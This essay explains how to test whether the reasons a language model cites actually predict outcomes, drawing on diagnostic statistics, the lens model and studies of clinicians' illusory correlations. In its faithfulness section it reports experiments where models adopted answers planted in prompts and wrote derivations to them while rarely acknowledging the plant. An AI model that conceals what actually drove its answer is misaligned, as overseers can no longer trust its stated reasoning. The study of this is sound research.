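# Testing whether the evidence a language model cites predicts the outcome

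## How to test a cited reason against the outcome

When people ask a large language model for a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a change to a program will work, it usually gives reasons with its answer. The same reasons recur across many cases, so each one can be tested like any other sign. The test compares how often the predicted outcome happens when the model gives the reason with how often it happens when the model does not. This requires a record of what the model wrote and a record of what happened, but no access to the model's internals.

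The reasons may appear in a chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, finds a third side of 13 cm and adds up the sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and the steps also appear to show how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues estimate that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

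Reasons may also appear in a rationale, a short explanation that comes with the answer. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, collected 30,300 rationales from four models that were labelling what teachers said in mathematics lessons. They treated each rationale as text that might carry information, without assuming that it records how the model arrived at its label. The test described here needs no stronger assumption, for rationales or for chains of thought.

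A cue is a feature of a case that someone could offer as evidence, such as a team's recent form or a word in a review. A cited cue is one named in the model's answer, whether or not the model used it. The outcome is whatever the tester chooses to compare the cue with.

### Truth, answer, correctness

The outcome can be the truth about the question being judged. Psychologists have long studied human judges this way with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge sees a state of the world only through a set of cues. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the model to organisations and language models, and writes the judgement as a weighted sum, J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ, where βᵢ is the weight the judge gives to cue Cᵢ. A cue's ecological validity, which is how well it tracks the world, is separate from its weight, and people systematically misjudge validity when they set weights. For example, Laubrock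 (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that readers deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a text rely on plausible but invalid signs of a human author, such as first-person pronouns and references to personal experience.

The outcome can instead be the model's own answer, in which case nobody needs to know the truth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases such as the profile of a heart patient and collected an answer and an explanation for each. They then took from the same dataset another case that differed in at most two features. Five predictor models had to guess what the original model would answer on the new case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

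normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations carried information about what the model would do next. The score did not depend on whether the patients had heart disease.

The outcome can also be whether the model was correct. Ahtisham and colleagues tested this, using labels from trained mathematics educators as the standard. Hedges such as "might" and "could" were more common in rationales for wrong labels than in rationales for right ones. Contrast words such as "but" and "however", which a reader could easily have taken as a sign of care, showed no detectable difference. They appeared 1.74 times per 100 words with wrong labels and 1.63 times with right ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

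A correct prediction does not show that the evidence was good, either. *EviDial* (2026) evaluated depression predictions from three models. Each model got 52 of 87 items right, and all three were right on the same 42. Only 8 of those 42 came with sufficient evidence for the predicted label. For 28 the evidence was partial or absent, and for 6 it was sufficient for the opposite label.

Faithfulness is a separate question. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they include everything that mattered to it. Their rough check for causal dependence is to reverse a stated reason. If the answer stays the same, the reason was irrelevant to it. In some experiments they review, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it and wrote a derivation leading to it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged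 the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A cited cue can predict the truth without having caused the model's answer. If a planted answer happens to be right, the derivation the model cites will agree with the truth even though it didn't produce the answer. Conversely, a model's answer could depend on first-person pronouns, and the model could report this accurately, even if the pronouns were worthless as evidence. Ahtisham and colleagues rely on this distinction when they argue that rationales can help catch errors even if they are unfaithful.

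Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which makes predicting the answer the test of faithfulness. This definition is practical because answers are easier to observe than a decision process. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead separates faithfulness, which is consistency with the model's decision process, from simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs from its explanations. It seems better to keep "faithfulness" for the question of cause, because an explanation can predict answers and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a model favors patches by one programmer, who happens to write small ones. "Small change" will then predict the model's answers quite well, although the programmer's name is the cause.

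### The two-by-two table

With one cue and a yes-or-no outcome, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Model cites the cue | a | b |
| Model does not cite the cue | c | d |

Medicine evaluates its diagnostic tests with the same table. In *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, the test result stands where the citation stands here, and the disease stands in place of the outcome. With N for the total number of cases, the quantities are:

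- base rate = (a + c) / N, how often the outcome occurs over all cases
- conditional rate = a / (a + b), how often it occurs when the model cites the cue
- rate without citation = c / (c + d)
- lift = conditional rate / base rate
- likelihood ratio = (a / (a + c)) / (b / (b + d)), how often the model cites the cue when the outcome occurs, divided by how often it cites the cue when the outcome does not occur

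Multiplying the odds of the outcome before reading the explanation by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading that the model cites the cue. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Lift is also 1 in exactly that case, so either measure shows whether a citation is informative. But lift can make a citation look much less informative than the likelihood ratio does when the base rate is high. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, while lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, because a rate can't exceed 100%. If 80% of all cases succeed, for example, the best possible cue has a lift of only 1.25.

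Lift has another weakness. Its denominator, the base rate, includes the very cases in which the model cites the cue, so the conditional rate is partly compared with itself. Let p be the share of cases in which the model cites the cue. A line of algebra gives

conditional rate − base rate = (1 − p) × (conditional rate − rate without citation)

The cleanest comparison is between the cases in which the model cites the cue and those in which it does not. If the model cites the cue in 90% of cases, a gap of 30 points between these two groups shrinks to 3 points when the cited cases are compared with the overall rate. This matters because the reasons worth testing are often the ones that a model gives nearly every time. Psychologists who study how people learn from experience also use the difference between cases with and without the cue. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection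 Against Illusions of Causality* explains that they call it Δp and define it as the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without the cue. Mayne and colleagues make a similar comparison when they look for features that models explain badly. They take the rate of highly misleading explanations (those that lead all five predictors to the wrong guess) when a feature changes, and divide it by the rate when the feature stays the same. For predictions of income, the ratio was about 1.4 for education and about 1.0 for sex, race and age.

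### An invented example: 1,000 code patches

In an invented example, a model predicts which of 1,000 code patches will pass their tests, and 800 of them pass. The model cites "small change" in 400 of its explanations, and 320 of those patches pass. It cites "matches an earlier fix" in 100 explanations, and 95 of those patches pass.

| | "small change" | "matches an earlier fix" |
|---|---|---|
| Model cites it, patch passes (a) | 320 | 95 |
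| Model cites it, patch fails (b) | 80 | 5 |
| Model does not cite it, patch passes (c) | 480 | 705 |
| Model does not cite it, patch fails (d) | 120 | 195 |
| Conditional rate | 80% | 95% |
| Rate without citation | 80% | 78.3% |
| Lift | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.00 | 4.75 |

The model cites "small change" for 320 of the 800 patches that pass and 80 of the 200 that fail. That is 40% of each group, so this reason doesn't help predict whether a patch will pass. When the model cites "matches an earlier fix", the odds of passing are 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for all patches.

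Success follows 320 of the 400 times the model cites "small change", but the success rate is the same for the other 600 patches, where the model said nothing about size. Someone who reads the explanations as they come in can mistake those 320 successes for evidence that the reason predicts the outcome, because people are bad at making this comparison. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* explains why judging whether two things are related requires all four combinations, here reason cited or not and success or failure. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes what happens when one combination is very common. In a classic experiment by Alloy and Abramson, participants pressed a button that had no effect on a green light, and they credited themselves with more control when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. *Base-rate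 expectations modulate the causal illusion* uses an everyday example, a bogus medicine for a symptom that often clears up by itself.

These experiments concern causes, and nobody in them was reading a model's explanations, so we are extrapolating if we say that a reviewer of patches would make the same mistake. But in both settings, success is frequent and a reason is nearly always available.

The pass rate is the same with and without the cue "small change", but the difference has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400 + 0.8 × 0.2/600), or about 2.6 points, so its 95% interval runs about 5 points either way. The data are consistent with a cue that predicts nothing, and also with one that raises the pass rate from 80% to 85%. The corresponding range for the likelihood ratio is 0.83 to 1.21. Halving the margin would take four times as many patches. The same calculation for "matches an earlier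 fix" gives a difference of 12 to 22 points and a likelihood ratio between 2.0 and 11.5. That cue is clearly informative, but the estimate of how informative it is rests on only five failures.

A cue can be informative without changing any decision. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, required a clinical test to produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone. "Matches an earlier fix" does not meet that standard. Someone who predicts that every patch will pass is right 800 times, and knowing the cue would not change any of those predictions, because 78% of the patches without it also pass. The cue can still be used to pick out 100 patches to merge without review, with a failure rate of 5% instead of 20%. That reduction may matter a lot, depending on how much harm a failure does.

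So far the outcome has been whether the patch actually passed. The same 400 citations of "small change" give quite different results when the outcome is the model's answer, or whether that answer was correct. Suppose the model answered "pass" every time it cited the cue. For the other 600 patches, it answered "pass" 300 times, and 270 of those patches passed. It answered "fail" for the remaining 300, of which only 90 failed.

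| Outcome | Model cites "small change" | Model does not cite it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch passes (truth) | 320 of 400, 80% | 480 of 600, 80% | 1.00 |
| Model answers "pass" | 400 of 400, 100% | 300 of 600, 50% | 1.43 |
| Model's answer is correct | 320 of 400, 80% | 360 of 600, 60% | 1.18 |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because the cue predicts the model's answer but not whether the patch passes, and yet the model is right more often when it cites the cue. This happens because most patches pass, and the model always answers "pass" when it writes "small change". When it doesn't cite size, it answers "fail" 300 times and is wrong in 210 of them. A tester who looked only at correctness would credit the size of the patch with accuracy that comes from the base rate. The table also can't show whether size influenced the model's answer, since every row would be the same if the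 programmer's name had influenced it instead.

### A cue in the case and a cue in the explanation

Whether a patch's size predicts success is a separate question from whether the model's mention of size predicts it. The answers can differ because a model can fail to mention that a patch is small, or call a patch small when it isn't.

Suppose that in the invented example, 600 of the 1,000 patches are small and 510 of them pass (85%), while 290 of the 400 larger ones pass (72.5%). Size is then a decent cue. But the model mentions it for only 400 of the small patches, and 320 of those pass (80%). Of the 200 small patches where it doesn't mention size, 190 pass (95%). The patches the model calls small therefore pass at the same 80% rate as the other 600, even though small patches pass more often than larger ones. A model could produce this pattern by mentioning size mainly when it had found no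 better reason to cite. Conversely, mentions of a worthless cue can predict success if the model happens to make them when other, unmentioned evidence is strong.

Real models leave present cues unmentioned quite often. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports on Llama-3.1-70B predicting grammatical features of languages. In one case the prompt contained the evidence, and the model gave a wrong prediction with the rationale "Insufficient direct evidence". A cue can also do its work without a mention. The experiments in *Unspoken Hints* (2025) added hints to reasoning problems. Correct hints raised accuracy, but when the hint was a bare answer, models often acknowledged it less than 10% of the time. On one dataset, hints in the form of leaked answers brought accuracy up to 87%, with acknowledgement at 1 to 3%. When the hint took the form of an equation, acknowledgement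 often went above 80%. A count of citations would badly understate the influence of the leaked answers and come much closer for the equations. (*What Counts as Evidence?*, also from 2026, finds a related gap between identifying a cue and being influenced by it.)

In the remaining combination, the model cites something that is not there. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), language models used people's public records to answer questions about them and quoted the records in support. Depending on the model, 1% to 30% of answers with citations contained a quotation that did not match the record word for word.

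Even when every quotation was verbatim, answers were right only 49% to 73% of the time. On 359 yes-or-no items where the right answer was "no", Mistral Medium gave 40 wrong answers with verbatim quotations and 32 right ones, and Gemma 4 gave 26 wrong and 5 right. These items put the models at some disadvantage, because any tendency to find something in a record counts as an error. Still, the explanation in *Reading Is Not Leaking* is persuasive: a model produces its answer and its quotation together, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the quotation. Confirming that a cited cue is in the case therefore does not show that the answer follows from it.

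### Carrying out the test

The first step is to list the cues before looking at any outcomes. Ahtisham and colleagues chose four families of words on theoretical grounds: words of causation, contrast, hedging and insight ("think", "realize"). They also ran an open search over 3,227 single words. Such a search finds cues that nobody would have listed. For instance, when a model labelled a teacher's remark as restating a pupil's words, "verbatim" in the rationale was associated with correct labels and "clarify" with wrong ones. But a cue found by searching was chosen because it fit the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

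Next, someone who hasn't seen the outcomes has to mark which cues each explanation cites. A labeller who knows that a patch failed will be tempted to read "a fairly small change" as a doubt rather than a reason.

The labels then need to be compared with human judgments, particularly when software assigns them. Ahtisham and colleagues quote a rationale that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a wrong label, which describes a teacher clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" belongs to the idea the teacher is explaining and has no evident connection with doubt about the label, though the paper reads it as a sign of the model's uncertainty. A word count cannot distinguish these two uses of "might", and it would also count the "because" in the same sentence as a sign of sound causal logic.

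To check labels, two people sort the same explanations independently and compare their results. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, two coders sorted the reasons that participants gave for judging a text to be human or AI-written. Their agreement was 0.935 on Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Such agreement shows that the categories are clear, but not that the reasons are good.

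Careless labelling adds noise and also biases the result towards "no information", so a finding of no lift is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose that a labeller finds 80 of the 100 patches for which the model cited "matches an earlier fix" and wrongly adds 80 others at random. The conditional rate falls from 95% to about 87%, and the lift from 1.19 to 1.08.

The natural baseline is the set of cases where the model doesn't cite the cue. But if the model tends to cite the cue in harder or easier cases than usual, the comparison cases have to match the cited ones in difficulty.

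The tester then computes confidence intervals, commonly with the bootstrap, as Mayne and colleagues do. The tester draws cases from the data at random, with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this many times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Related cases have to be drawn together. Laubrock's study of authorship, for example, resamples each human text as one unit with all the AI versions derived from it. A thousand patches from forty projects hold less information than a thousand unrelated patches, so drawing them individually will make the interval too narrow.

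Testing many cues calls for a correction. If twenty worthless cues are each tested at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks informative is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The choice of correction can change a result, as it does for the word families of Ahtisham and colleagues. Hedging and insight, both with p below 0.001, pass easily. Causation, which they present as the primary marker of correctness, has p = 0.015 and misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests. It passes Holm's version, which gives the same protection against false positives but loosens the threshold as it moves from the smallest p-value to the largest. The causation effect also rests on rare words, which appear 0.18 times per 100 words in correct rationales and 0.12 times in incorrect ones. In rationales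 of about twenty words, that is one causal word in every 28 correct rationales and one in every 42 incorrect ones, so most rationales contain none.

The last step is to repeat the test on new cases. Ahtisham and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of their rationales to recognise correct labels and scored them on the other 6,110. The best classifier had a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an accuracy of 81.1%. If the precision and recall are for the class "correct", these figures imply that about 54% of the held-out labels were correct. The classifier's verdict of "correct" then has a lift of about 1.5 and a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. That is a real signal, but it is smaller than one might infer from the F1 score of 0.83, which combines precision and recall, because calling every label correct would already score 0.70.

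The split was random over annotations, and several models had labelled the same remarks, so rationales about a single remark could fall on both sides of the split. Testing on lessons from other classrooms would be stricter, and some cues would probably fail. Even within this dataset, correct labels tended to come with shorter rationales for most kinds of remark, but with longer ones when the teacher was asking pupils to respond to each other's ideas. Lift can also change simply because the base rate differs. For example, a likelihood ratio of 4.75 gives a lift of 1.19 where 80% of patches pass, and 1.65 where half of them do.

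## Clinicians who relied on signs that predicted nothing

Decades before language models existed, psychologists encountered reasons that people often cited but that were uninformative. In the 1960s, clinical psychologists often supported a diagnosis by pointing to signs in a patient's Draw-a-Person or Rorschach test. In the first, patients drew a man, a woman and themselves. In the second, they described what they saw in inkblots. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 2013) cites a survey in which these were the two most widely used psychological tests of any kind. Clinicians consulted such tests when deciding, for example, whether to commit someone to a mental hospital or whether a patient was a suicide risk.

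Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies of specific claims about the drawings had typically failed to support them. Clinicians went on using the test and citing the same signs anyway.

### Drawings, inkblots and handwriting

Loren and Jean Chapman explained this in 1967 as illusory correlation, their term for reporting that two kinds of event go together when they are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how the Chapmans showed it. They first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms, and the clinicians largely agreed. Ninety-one percent took atypical eyes as a sign of suspiciousness, and 82 percent linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence.

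The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to drawings. The Chapmans assigned them at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any symptom, and every sign had a lift of 1. When they asked the students afterwards which features had gone with which symptoms, the students named the clinicians' pairs, such as atypical eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worries about manliness.

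This result weakens any claim by the clinicians that they learned their signs from years of seeing patients, because the students found the same signs in random data in a single sitting.

A second study, in 1969, used inkblots and homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. An overwhelming majority of clinicians named certain responses as signs of it, among them feminine clothing and figures of ambiguous sex. Students who looked at responses and personality statements with no relation between them reported these signs too. (The Rorschach test isn't useless for everything. It does help to identify schizophrenia, so a verdict on a sign always concerns a particular outcome.)

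Random pairing doesn't show what people do when the evidence directly contradicts their beliefs. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, tested this with graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. Their participants, who knew nothing about graphology, studied 40 cases, each pairing a student's handwritten copy of a 143-word recipe with an invented personality profile. King and Koehler took six claims from graphology handbooks, such as that large writing indicates egotism and small writing modesty. In the first experiment they paired samples and profiles at random. In the second they built in a near-perfect correlation of 0.98. For some participants the correlation matched the graphologists' claims, and for others it was reversed, so that large writing went with modesty.

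In both experiments, participants' judgements were biased towards the graphologists' claims even after King and Koehler accounted for the actual relation. This doesn't mean that everyone in the reversed condition got the direction wrong, since someone who noticed the reversal but underestimated it would also show the bias. Still, 40 cases of nearly perfect counterevidence did not remove the bias, which King and Koehler attribute to the words themselves, because "large" and "egotism" are close in meaning.

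Graphology also shows that people can agree on what a sign means even when it predicts little. In a review of over 200 studies, cited by King and Koehler, graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at 0.42 with one another, and those of untrained people at 0.30. When all writers copied the same text, a generous estimate of the accuracy of such inferences was a correlation of 0.12. If half of all writers had a trait and a graphologist attributed it to half of them, about 56% of those attributions would be correct, compared with 50% by chance, a lift of 1.12. Estimates of the share of French organisations that used graphology in hiring ranged from 38% to 93%.

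The participants' mistake is easier to defend in students than in clinicians. A person with good reason to expect a relation should not give it up after a few dozen cases, and in ordinary life similar words often do describe things that go together. But the students had no way of knowing the research, while the clinicians kept using signs that earlier studies had contradicted. Formal teaching doesn't obviously help. Watts and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowling and Graham with the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and ten statements about behaviour that had no relation to its scales. Undergraduates saw a relation for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine.

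### How a useless sign convinces its user

Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients, half of whom are suspicious of other people, and 40 of the 100 draw atypical eyes. Atypical eyes don't predict suspiciousness, so 20 of those 40 patients are suspicious, as are 30 of the other 60.

Selective memory is the first reason the sign seems more accurate than it is. Watts and colleagues point out that people notice and recall cases that fit an expectation more easily than cases that don't. A clinician who remembers all 20 hits but only 10 of the 20 misses will recall 30 patients with atypical eyes, of whom 20 were suspicious, so a sign that is right half the time will seem right two-thirds of the time.

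Comparison with the patients who drew ordinary eyes could correct this impression, because half of them were suspicious too. But ordinary eyes don't stand out, and people are bad at remembering things that did not happen. The clinician therefore has a figure for patients with the sign, which makes the sign look predictive, but no figure for patients without it.

Clinicians may also misjudge which patients have the sign. Whether eyes look atypical is partly a matter of opinion, and King and Koehler suggest that people interpret ambiguous features to fit their expectations. Suppose the clinician knows the diagnoses and counts another 10 suspicious patients, whose eyes are borderline, as having atypical eyes. Then 30 of the 50 patients with the sign are suspicious, compared with 20 of the 50 without it. This error is worse than forgetting because even a complete two-by-two table made from the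 clinician's notes would show a false relation. This is why someone who doesn't know the outcomes should mark the cues.

Clinicians may keep relying on a sign that predicts nothing because feedback is often missing, or arrives only for the cases that the sign picked out. In 1981 Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski reported that doctors at an outpatient clinic ordered chest X-rays only for patients with features linked to some cases of pneumonia, and not for patients with the features of other cases. Doctors who do this will seldom discover the pneumonia that these features miss.

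Complete feedback doesn't always help either. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) asked participants to guess whether good and bad behaviours came from members of a large group or a small one. Participants knew only which group was larger, and they soon saw which kind of behaviour was more common. They linked the common behaviour with the large group whether or not they were told the right answer after each guess. The error appeared in their guesses as well as in later memory tests, so selective recall at the end can't fully explain it. It seems two things can look connected merely because both are frequent.

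Finally, a sign that fits a story raises confidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the illusion of validity in their 1973 paper *On the Psychology of Prediction*. People predict the outcome that most resembles the description they are given, and the better the fit, the more confident they are. If a description matches the stereotype of a librarian, they feel sure that the person is a librarian, even when the description is thin or unreliable. Several signs that agree raise confidence further, although highly correlated signs add little information beyond the first. Graphologists have many signs to fit into such a story. Most services claim to use at least 100 features of handwriting, and one company claims more than 400.

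Kahneman had seen the illusion in himself as a young officer in the Israeli army. He watched candidates for officer training work through a group task on an obstacle field and formed clear views about who could lead. Months later, ratings from the candidates' commanders at the training school showed that these views had been only slightly better than guesses. After learning this, he and his colleagues judged the next group just as confidently. They knew that their judgments were generally poor, but each new candidate still made a clear impression.

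In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes proposed a remedy: make people compare the prior odds with the likelihood ratio, so that they had to use all four cells of the table. Watts and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested it in an experiment.

### Brunswik's lens model

The Chapmans' clinicians were wrong about what atypical eyes indicated, because they were not a sign of suspiciousness. Asking the clinicians to list signs does not establish whether they also gave eyes much weight when they diagnosed real patients. Brunswik's lens model distinguishes a cue's validity, or how well it indicates what is being judged, from the weight a judge gives it. Researchers can study validity without a judge, which is why Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, wrote of "psychological research without a subject".

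Later researchers turned the model into an equation. They fit two linear regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the judgement. The correlation between judgement and outcome, which they call achievement, then splits into two parts:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and its prediction from the cues, so it measures how informative the cues are together.
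- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgement and its prediction from the cues, so it measures how consistently the judge follows them.
- G is the correlation between the two predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the cues as the world does.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, which can come from cues that nobody recorded or from combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't capture.

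The equation holds because least squares makes each regression's errors uncorrelated with all the cues, so only the match between their predictions and the match between their errors can contribute to achievement.

Two judges can do equally badly for different reasons. In this example, C is zero for both. The first judge has nearly worthless cues (Rₑ = 0.16) but weighs them perfectly (G = 1) and applies them consistently (Rₛ = 0.9), so achievement is 0.144. The second has excellent cues (Rₑ = 0.8) and is equally consistent but weighs the cues badly (G = 0.2), so achievement is again 0.144. Better weights would help the second judge a great deal but wouldn't help the first. Both judges follow their cues closely, so their reasons could sound equally methodical.

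A 2008 meta-analysis of lens-model studies by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, cited in *Whose Alignment?*, is part of the evidence that human judges get the weights wrong. The weights people state can also differ from the weights they use. A 2003 study of prescribing for depression, also cited there, found that practitioners gave the cues different weights in their decisions from those in the guidelines.

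### The lens model applied to language models

*Whose Alignment?* fits the judge's half of the lens model twice, once to an organisation's past decisions and once to a language model's decisions on the same cases. It compares the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Accuracy here means agreement with the organisation, so a high score on lending would not show that the favoured applicants repay their loans.

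The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. Half of the decisions found a violation. The similarity between the weights a model gave these features and the court's weights ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across ten models and three kinds of prompt, models with weights closer to the court's agreed more often with its decisions (r = 0.85). GPT-5.4-mini had itself coded the features from the case texts, which might have given it an advantage, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same.

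The second test used German consumer credit records, and the models resembled the consistent judge with bad weights. Five models agreed with the lender on 44% to 54% of 600 applications, where guessing gives 50% and a regression on the cues reached 71.5%. A regression predicted each model's approvals with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen approved case ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing. The models followed the cues closely, but their weights were almost unrelated to the lender's, with similarity ranging from −0.25 to 0.06.

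The models also labelled how strongly each cue counted, so their stated weights can be compared with their fitted weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. *Whose Alignment?* contrasts this with fitted weights showing that models used protected attributes less than the lender did. The contrast is weaker for Claude, because foreign-worker status made up 0.15 of its fitted weight before the researchers told it the lender's policy, slightly more than the lender's 0.13. The figure fell to 0.03 after they told it the policy.

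Laubrock studies what happens inside the judge, which is possible with a language model but hard with a clinician. He describes two lenses in series. The first is the model's encoding of a text's cues in its internal states, and the second is its readout of those states into an answer. He measured the first by training probes, which are simple classifiers meant to recover the right answer from the internal states, and the second by scoring the models' answers.

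His main task was to tell German texts written by humans from texts written by AI. In six open-weight models, the probes separated the two well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A preference for answering "human" can't cause that, because it would shift the answers to all texts alike. A pilot study with four commercial models shows the difference between such a preference and a reversed ranking. Each model recognised at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI-written. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well (AUC 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), so its errors came mostly from a misplaced threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked the messages worse than chance (AUC 0.20 to 0.34).

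Post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the open models' answers on authorship less accurate on average. It improved answers on whether negated statements were true, which several raw models had judged badly even though the probes could already recover the truth. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages, where the model now used the evidence in reverse.

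A probe can recover information that the model never uses, and Laubrock did not test the reasons that models cite. Still, his results make it risky to infer that a model had no better evidence just because the reason it cited was useless. The texts in his study contained evidence that the models encoded but failed to use, unlike the drawings the clinicians interpreted, which contained no sign of suspiciousness.

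### A judge without a memory

A language model normally keeps no record of earlier cases between answers, so it can't remember the hits and forget the misses, or learn which of last month's patients turned out to be suspicious. Selective memory and selective feedback therefore can't explain why it repeats a useless reason, unless the prompt or stored notes supply past cases.

People can associate words without such a record. King and Koehler's participants had no experience of graphology and still favoured its claims. A language model's training text will include many mentions of wary eyes and big-headed geniuses, and perhaps the test manuals as well, so the model could plausibly cite the clinicians' signs without data from any patient. Training can also produce useless reasons in other ways, as a later case about loan decisions shows. One could test the word-association account by putting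 King and Koehler's 40 cases into a single prompt, with the true relation reversed, and asking the model which handwriting features go with which traits.

Language models don't consistently share the human habit of neglecting base rates either. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts was AI-written, the raw models adjusted their answers less than the figure warranted, which looks like the human error, but most of the post-trained models adjusted too much.

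The people who read a model's explanations do have memories, however, and everything that misled the clinicians can mislead them too. The clinicians had to find the atypical eyes in the drawing themselves, whereas a model's readers receive the sign already picked out and fitted into a coherent account. If Kahneman and Tversky are right, this is the form most likely to inspire confidence.

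## Explanations of text labels compared with the words that predict them

The Chapmans knew that atypical eyes had no predictive value in their experiment because they had assigned the statements to the drawings at random. Words in film reviews and news reports are not randomly assigned, so anyone checking the words that a model cites from them needs a separate estimate of how well each word predicts the label. A linear classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled texts, can provide this estimate. It gives each word a weight for each label and adds up the weights of the words in a new text. These weights can be inspected, and they serve the same purpose as the lens model's regression on the outcome.

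*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) used this method to check explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model labelled each text and explained its label, and Patil counted how many of the classifier's most important words appeared in the explanation. The outcome was whether the model's label was correct.

### How a word supports or contradicts a label

Patil scored each word, and each two-word phrase, in a text as follows:

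contribution = TF-IDF of the word in the text × the classifier's weight for the word

TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the other texts. A word supports the label if its contribution is positive and contradicts it if negative. Patil listed the few strongest words of each kind and calculated each list's coverage, the share of its words that the explanation mentions. Token matching ignores capitalization, punctuation and inflection, so "films" matches "film", while exact matching requires the identical string.

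Take an invented review: "The villain is weak and the start is slow, but the acting is superb and the ending moving." With invented weights, a sentiment classifier might score it like this:

| Word | TF-IDF | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 3.0 | +1.20 |
| moving | 0.35 | 1.2 | +0.42 |
| acting | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| ending | 0.22 | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| slow | 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
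| weak | 0.32 | −2.0 | −0.64 |

If "villain" and "start" have no weight, the total is +0.52 and the classifier labels the review positive. The supporting words are "superb", "moving" and "acting", and the contradicting words are "weak", "slow" and "ending".

Suppose the language model also outputs "positive", with the explanation "the reviewer found the acting superb and the ending moving". The explanation contains all three supporting words and one of the three contradicting words, so coverage is 100% for supporting words and 33% for contradicting words. The contradicting word is "ending". The explanation cites the ending in the film's favour, but the classifier counts the word against the film because reviewers in these invented data mention endings mostly to complain about them.

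Now suppose the model wrongly answers "negative" and explains that "the villain is weak and the start slow, and good acting can't make up for it". The explanation mentions one supporting word and two contradicting ones, so coverage is 33% for supporting words and 67% for contradicting words. This fits the pattern Patil calls support-contra asymmetry, where explanations of wrong labels mention fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of correct labels do.

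But the second explanation cites words that favour the model's answer. They count as contradicting only because the signs refer to the classifier's answer, "positive". If the signs referred to the model's answer, coverage would be 67% for supporting words and 33% for contradicting ones. Patil is inconsistent about which answer the signs refer to. The detailed formula uses the class that the classifier predicts, but other passages use "the predicted label", which elsewhere in the paper means the language model's label.

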